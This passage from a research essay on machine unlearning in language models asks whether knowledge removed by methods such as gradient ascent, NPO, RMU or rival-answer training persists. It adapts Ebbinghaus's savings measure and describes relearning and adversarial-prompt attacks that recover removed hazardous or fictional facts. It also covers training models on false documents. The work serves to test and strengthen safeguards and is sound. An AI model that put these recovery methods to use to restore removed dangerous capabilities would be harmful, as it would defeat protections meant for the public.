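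When O'Brien and colleagues later retrained the models on the real papers, the false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On their other tests, adding the documents didn't improve on filtering alone and sometimes made results worse. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores for hazardous knowledge, which the researchers hadn't expected.

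The paper offers two explanations. False biology still uses biological language, and the models may have become familiar enough with that language to guess better on the tests without knowing more facts. Also, because Claude rewrote the passages one at a time, the false claims didn't agree with one another, so the models may never have formed a consistent set of wrong beliefs. The second explanation fits the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose false documents did agree with one another and changed how models behaved in new situations.

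The experiment can't rank the two methods because it had no gradient ascent group. It also didn't test replacing an old answer, because the filtered models had learned little of the true biology and so learned the false version before the true one. In the list experiments, this order produces proactive interference, and the slight slowing on multiple-choice questions may be a weak form of it. A developer who starts with an unfiltered model faces the opposite order, because that model has already learned the true answers well.

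O'Brien and colleagues also tested training models on rival behaviour rather than rival facts. They used two chat models of 1.7 billion weights, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They had Claude rewrite answers to harmful requests so that the answers appeared to comply but gave useless instructions, then trained the models on the results. Their attacks included five epochs of retraining on 3,900 harmful examples. In these tests, training on useless instructions gave little protection, but circuit breaking, which disrupts the old response without teaching a new one, was effective.

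## How to tell whether the old knowledge is still there

A model that relearns a fact slowly may have lost it, or may still have it but produce a rival response that takes time to undo. Psychologists face a similar problem with people who can't recall a word, and have developed tests that detect memories too weak for recall. These tests have counterparts for language models.

### Savings and recognition in people

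The oldest of these measures is savings, which the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), introduced in experiments on himself. He memorised rows of 13 nonsense syllables, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and then learned them again. If *L* is the time he needed at first and *L<sub>t</sub>* the time he needed after the wait, then

Savings = (*L* − *L<sub>t</sub>*) / *L*

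When Ebbinghaus relearned a list, he saved about a third of the original work after a day and about a fifth after a month. In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment with one volunteer, who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists, and got similar results.

Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, give a mathematical argument for using savings. Suppose a memory gains strength in proportion to the time spent learning it, and a fraction *f* of that strength is left after a delay. If the original learning took time *L*, relearning has to supply only the missing strength, which takes *L*(1 − *f*), so savings equals *f* exactly. The result doesn't depend on how well the person originally learned the material.

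Savings can also detect memories that a recognition test misses. *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes a design that the psychologist Thomas Nelson introduced in 1971. People learn pairs such as "17–queen" and come back weeks later for a memory test. The experimenter takes the pairs they missed, leaves about half unchanged, and shuffles the rest so that each number gets a noun from another missed pair. People have seen all the numbers and nouns before, so if they learn the unchanged pairs faster than the shuffled ones, some memory of the original pairings must remain.

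In 1978 Nelson found savings for pairs that people could neither recall nor recognise. Groninger and Groninger found the same with 35 students. After one more look at the pairs, the students recalled 38% of the unchanged ones and 25% of the shuffled ones. With no time limit for answering, the difference was smaller (38% against 31%).

Groninger and Groninger suggest that a link too weak to detect may have needed only one more exposure. Students may also have thought of the same memory aid again, such as the gold rush of 1849 for "49–money". Some of the savings would then come from the student's knowledge of history rather than from a surviving link between the number and the word.

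Recognition tests are easier to give, and they can show that interference has blocked a memory without erasing it. MacLeod describes experiments that Rosa Heine published in 1914, in which later learning clearly reduced people's recall of nonsense syllables but never their recognition of them. This suggests that the syllables were still in memory and that people had trouble retrieving them. The result doesn't always hold, because a 1947 study by Peixotto found that later learning also impaired recognition.

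### The same measures for a model

For a language model, the equivalent of a recall test is an open question, such as "What is the name of the Hendersons' dog?" The equivalent of a recognition test is to offer several names and compare the probabilities the model gives them, much as Shone and Dunlap did with 23 altered models. Sondej and Yang's best output-based removal method stopped the model from producing the harmful answers but not from recognising them, which matches the pattern in Heine's experiments.

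Measuring savings takes a retraining test and a never-taught model. Nobody can time how long the original model took to learn one fact during its first training, so the never-taught model supplies the comparison:

Savings = 1 − (steps the altered model needs to reach a set score) / (steps the never-taught model needs)

Suppose that researchers retrain three models on the same facts until each answers 80% of the questions correctly. The figures are invented.

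| Model | Steps needed | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Never-taught | 1,000 | 0%, by definition |
| Altered by gradient ascent | 150 | 85% |
| Altered by rival-response training | 400 | 60% |

Both altered models seem to have kept a good deal of the old knowledge, and rival-response training seems to have removed more. But a saving of 85% doesn't mean that 85% of the old trace survived. Murre and Chessa's argument assumes that learning proceeds at a steady rate, and they cite Nelson's objection that without this assumption savings scores of different sizes can't be compared. Ebbinghaus's data fit the assumption well, but a network might go 800 steps with almost no improvement and then learn most of the facts in the next 200. A slight trace that got the model past the slow part would save 80% of the steps. Researchers should therefore report savings at several target scores, and treat the percentages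 as a ranking rather than as amounts of knowledge.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to estimate savings in a real experiment. The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B and TOFU's invented authors, and the never-taught model had learned only the authors in the retain set. The measure was extraction strength, roughly how much of an answer the model can complete after seeing the beginning. Retraining included the removed facts.

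| Passes through the retraining data | Never-taught | RMU | NPO | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 4% | 9% | 6% |
| 1 | 7% | 46% | 14% | 12% |
| 3 | 10% | 79% | 26% | 20% |
| 5 | 13% | 94% | 40% | 32% |
| 10 | 37% | 100% | 82% | 75% |

Pruning, Chen and colleagues' own method, sets weights to zero if they matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. The never-taught model took ten passes to reach 37%. RMU reached it within one pass, NPO after about four and a half and pruning after about five and a half, assuming steady progress between measurements. RMU therefore needed over 90% fewer passes than the never-taught model, NPO about 55% fewer and pruning about 45% fewer. RMU had the lowest score before retraining, so anyone who tested the models only at release would have ranked it best.

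The figure for pruning may be too favourable. Pruning also left the model scoring about a third lower than the never-taught model on the material it was meant to keep, and a damaged model may be slower to learn anything.

### Obstacle or absence

The hypothetical savings of 60% after rival-response training could mislead for a related reason. To answer "Biscuit" again, the model has to stop answering "Pepper". Perhaps the link to "Biscuit" is as strong as it is after gradient ascent, and the extra 250 steps were needed only to weaken "Pepper". Slow relearning would then indicate a strong obstacle rather than a missing trace. Ebbinghaus had already pointed out that interference from other lists should make relearning take more work, so savings has always measured obstacles and losses together.

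Savings can be negative. In the three-answer example, where no trace can survive outside the three logits, training B up to a probability of 90% takes about 7,600 steps if all three answers start level. It takes 8,400 steps after rival training and 10,500 after gradient ascent, so the savings are −10% and −39%. Gradient ascent leaves an obstacle too, because retraining first has to raise the old answer to the level of an untrained one.

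An obstacle still protects a model against someone who retrains it directly on the old facts, but ordinary fine-tuning might gradually remove the obstacle and restore any knowledge it was blocking. If the knowledge is absent, such training has nothing to uncover.

One way to check whether old knowledge remains behind a rival response is to leave the rival out of the choices. MacLeod describes how psychologists did this in a dispute about eyewitness memory. In 1978 Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of a car accident that included either a stop sign or a yield sign. People who then heard a question mentioning the wrong sign were more likely than others to pick it when they later had to choose between the two. Loftus thought the question had altered the original memory. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza ran similar experiments, but had people choose between the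 original detail and one that nobody had mentioned. They found no evidence that the misleading information had impaired memory of the original.

Researchers can remove the rival from a model's list of plausible answers and see where the old answer ranks among the rest. In the outcompeted model from the dog example, "Pepper" has a probability of 95% and "Biscuit" 3%. Without "Pepper", "Biscuit" has 60% of what is left, compared with about half a per cent in the never-taught model. One question is weak evidence, because a model might rank a name highly by chance. Researchers can instead use hundreds of four-option questions, remove the rival from each, and check whether the model ranks the correct answer first more often than a model without the knowledge would, which is about a third of the time.

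After gradient ascent, the same ranking might put the correct answer last far too often, which would also suggest that the model had once learned it. Researchers should look for differences from the never-taught model in either direction. Passing this test doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the test covers only the model's output. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model gave almost the same probabilities as one that had never learned Korean, but it relearned Korean much faster.

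A second check is to weaken the rival responses before measuring savings. Researchers would train the altered model on neutral text, containing neither the old answers nor the rivals, until the rivals were no more likely than in the never-taught model. They would then retrain it on the old facts and count the steps. The never-taught model would get the same neutral training first to keep the comparison fair. If the rival-trained model now needed 150 steps instead of 400, the other 250 had been spent overcoming the rivals. If it still needed 400, rival-response training had probably weakened the old trace itself.

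Neutral training may bring the old answers back before anyone reteaches them, as training on ordinary web pages did in Doshi and Stickland's experiments. That would be stronger evidence than any savings score that some of the old knowledge survived. But neutral training may not weaken the rival response at all, in which case the check is inconclusive.

Both checks work best with a never-taught model, which few developers of large models can afford. Researchers could instead adapt Nelson's shuffled pairs, teaching the altered model some of the removed facts correctly and others with the answers swapped between questions. The same rival responses and general damage to the model would affect both sets, so faster learning of the correct answers would suggest that a trace of the old knowledge survives. This would work less well after gradient ascent, which makes the correct answers in particular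 less likely and so gives the swapped ones an advantage.

### Retraining that proves nothing

A retraining test can miss knowledge if the retraining is too weak or too destructive. One important choice is the optimizer, the algorithm that turns each batch's gradients into changes to the weights. Chen and colleagues retrained the same models with different optimizers, holding the learning rate and data fixed. The last column shows the never-taught model's score on the material it should keep.

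| Optimizer | Never-taught | RMU | NPO | Retained ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 6% | 4% | 9% | 0.59 |
| SGD | 6% | 4% | 9% | 0.59 |
| Adafactor | 8% | 9% | 9% | 0.30 |
| AdamW | 11% | 13% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Adagrad | 8% | 60% | 21% | 0.58 |

Retraining with Adagrad would suggest that RMU had mostly hidden the facts, while retraining only with SGD would suggest that it had removed them permanently. But the SGD retraining was too weak to show this, since it recovered nothing from any method and also taught nothing to the never-taught model. Adafactor cut every model's retained ability by half or more. AdamW also did a lot of damage at this learning rate, but at a tenth of the rate it brought RMU's figure to 46% without such damage.

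The never-taught model also shows whether the retraining can teach the facts at all. If that model can't learn them under some setting, however long the retraining lasts, an altered model's failure to relearn them under that setting isn't evidence that its old knowledge is gone.

Measuring only how much a score rises after retraining can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B, which lowered its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 58% to 56%. Retraining on general material then lowered the score by almost three more points. By that measure the noisy model looks extremely durable, but the noise had removed no knowledge for retraining to restore. A wrecked model can look durable too. After gradient ascent, Zephyr-7B scored 24% on cybersecurity and 25% after retraining, but its score on MMLU's general questions was also about 25%,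 which is no better than guessing.

Some methods aim directly at slow relearning, which makes the choice of optimizer matter even more. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up how far the model's error is above its minimum at every step of retraining:

Delay = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [error after *t* steps − lowest possible error]

A model that relearns slowly has a long delay. For plain gradient descent with a particular step size, and a loss surface shaped like a simple bowl, Tran and Woo prove that

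Delay ≤ (*λ*<sub>max</sub> / *λ*<sub>min</sub>) × (current loss − lowest possible loss)

where *λ*<sub>max</sub> and *λ*<sub>min</sub> measure how sharply the surface curves in its most and least curved directions. Their removal method combines gradient ascent, which raises the loss, with random noise and a steady shrinking of the weights, which they use to slow recovery.

The ratio of curvatures is a property of the surface, and it can be large whether or not the old knowledge survives. Gradient descent is slow on a surface that is steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, because steps small enough for the steep direction make little progress in the flat one. Optimizers such as AdamW adjust the step for each weight separately and can often make faster progress. A long delay under gradient descent could therefore be another obstacle, which disappears when somebody uses a different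 optimizer. Tran and Woo acknowledge that their measure depends on the training algorithm, and their proof covers only one algorithm.

### Questions that a model can guess

Even with sound retraining, the questions may be too easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. If an altered model scores 25%, then rises to 46% after retraining on some of the questions, it may have recovered a lot of biology or only learned to pick the longest option. A model that was never taught the biology would learn the same shortcut from the same retraining, so comparing the two would show how much of the rise came from knowledge.

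Guessing also complicates the findings of *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026), which tested models with reworded questions and which Microsoft publicised that November. The researchers removed two of TOFU's invented authors, the subjects of 40 questions, from Llama 3.2 3B. They first measured forget quality, the standard TOFU score, which is the p-value of a test for differences between the altered model and one never taught about those authors. A score near 1 means the test found almost no difference. They then asked the models the same questions in eight styles of adversarial prompt, and another language model judged how much of the correct answer each response contained.

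| Model | Forget quality | Responses judged to reveal the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| Plausible wrong answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

SimNPO had the best forget quality of the methods, but it still appeared to reveal three-quarters of the answers. With only 40 questions, the statistical test could easily miss a real difference, and forget quality doesn't cover adversarial prompts.

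The fourth row shows the method of Mekala and colleagues, the only one in the table that uses a rival response. It did no better than NPO, and the two differed by only 8 responses out of 320, too few to favour either.

These recovery rates are probably too high, however, because Gupta and colleagues report no rate for a model that was never taught the facts. In their main example, the fact recovered from SimNPO's model is that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a never-taught model could guess from the surname. The judge was also lenient. It gave 0.74 out of 1 to an answer that his parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. Gupta and colleagues checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge on seven.

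If a never-taught model reached 60% by guessing, NPO's 72.8% would mean the model had kept a little under half of the original's lead over the never-taught model, instead of nearly all of it. Some of the knowledge clearly survived. The model trained on plausible wrong answers also stated, in the exact words of the reference answer, that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. A model that had never read about him would be very unlikely to produce that sentence.

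Translating the questions into seven other languages recovered only about 3% of the answers. For this test, Gupta and colleagues used a different measure, based on word overlap, and gave no figure for the original model. The low rate might therefore reflect the measure or a small model's weakness in those languages rather than successful removal.

### An experiment that could settle the question

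To find out whether a rival response makes removal last, researchers could begin by training two models from scratch in the same way. One model's training data would include several thousand invented facts, scattered among ordinary text. The other, the never-taught model, would train on data without those facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with almost seven billion weights from scratch, so this is feasible at a useful size. Using invented facts would make the whole experiment safe to publish. The facts should be part of the original training, not added later by fine-tuning, because Deeb and Roger found that facts from fine-tuning were much easier to remove.

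The researchers should choose the answers at random so that nobody can guess one or work it out from another. With 2,000 facts in the final test, a score would have a standard error of about one percentage point, which is small enough to detect differences that earlier experiments would have missed.

They would then alter copies of the first model in several ways. Some copies would get suppression, through gradient ascent or NPO. Others would get one kind of rival response each:

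- a single wrong answer to each question
- several plausible wrong answers
- "I don't know"
- a set of false documents that agree with one another

For a fair comparison, the copies must be equally likely to give the old answers before retraining, and must perform equally well on everything else. Researchers can save each copy at many stages of removal and compare only the stages that match. Chen and colleagues did part of this when they compared pruning with RMU. Among models with about the same retained ability, retraining raised extraction strength two to five times as much after RMU as after pruning. In a separate comparison, RMU lowered extraction strength slightly more than pruning did, but retraining then raised it about ten times as much after RMU as after pruning.

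The never-taught model should also go through every removal method. It has nothing to remove, so the resulting models would have the obstacle without the old trace. Suppose the never-taught model needs 1,000 steps to learn the facts, or 1,250 if it has first learned the rivals. The obstacle then adds 250 steps. If the model that once knew the facts needs 400 steps after the same rival training, its old knowledge has saved it 850 steps. The model altered by gradient ascent in the earlier example also saved 850 steps, so the rivals would have slowed relearning without weakening the trace.

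Retraining should use several optimizers and learning rates, and three kinds of text: some of the removed facts, related material and unrelated material. The researchers would discard any setting where the never-taught model learned nothing when trained on the facts themselves, or where training badly damaged its other abilities. For each altered model they would report the fastest recovery, since anyone trying to restore the knowledge would keep the best attempt. After every run, they would test the model on facts they had held out of retraining, as Deeb and Roger did.

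The three views predict different results:

| Test | A rival response lasts longer | Both methods only hide | Only knowledge never learned stays absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning the removed facts | Slower after a rival than after suppression | Fast after both | Faster than in the never-taught model after every method |
| Relearning after neutral training | Still slower, if the rival weakened the old trace | Fast after both | Still faster than in the never-taught model |
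| Facts held out of retraining | Fewer return after a rival | Most return after both | Some return after every method |

The second and third views could both be right, since the second is about two common methods and the third is about any method applied after training. The third view would be wrong if even one altered model matched the never-taught model on every test. Methods such as CIR and distillation would be the most likely to produce such a model, so the experiment should include them.

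A mixed result is quite possible. Relearning might at first be slower after training a rival response than after suppression, but equally fast once neutral training had weakened the rival. In that case, a rival response would delay someone who retrained the model directly on the old facts, but would give little lasting protection to a model that many companies fine-tune for their own purposes.

Researchers would also learn little about skills from the experiment. Finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program has no single correct answer that they could choose at random or replace with a rival, so they would need a separate experiment with a harmless skill, such as using an invented programming language that only one of the two models had learned.
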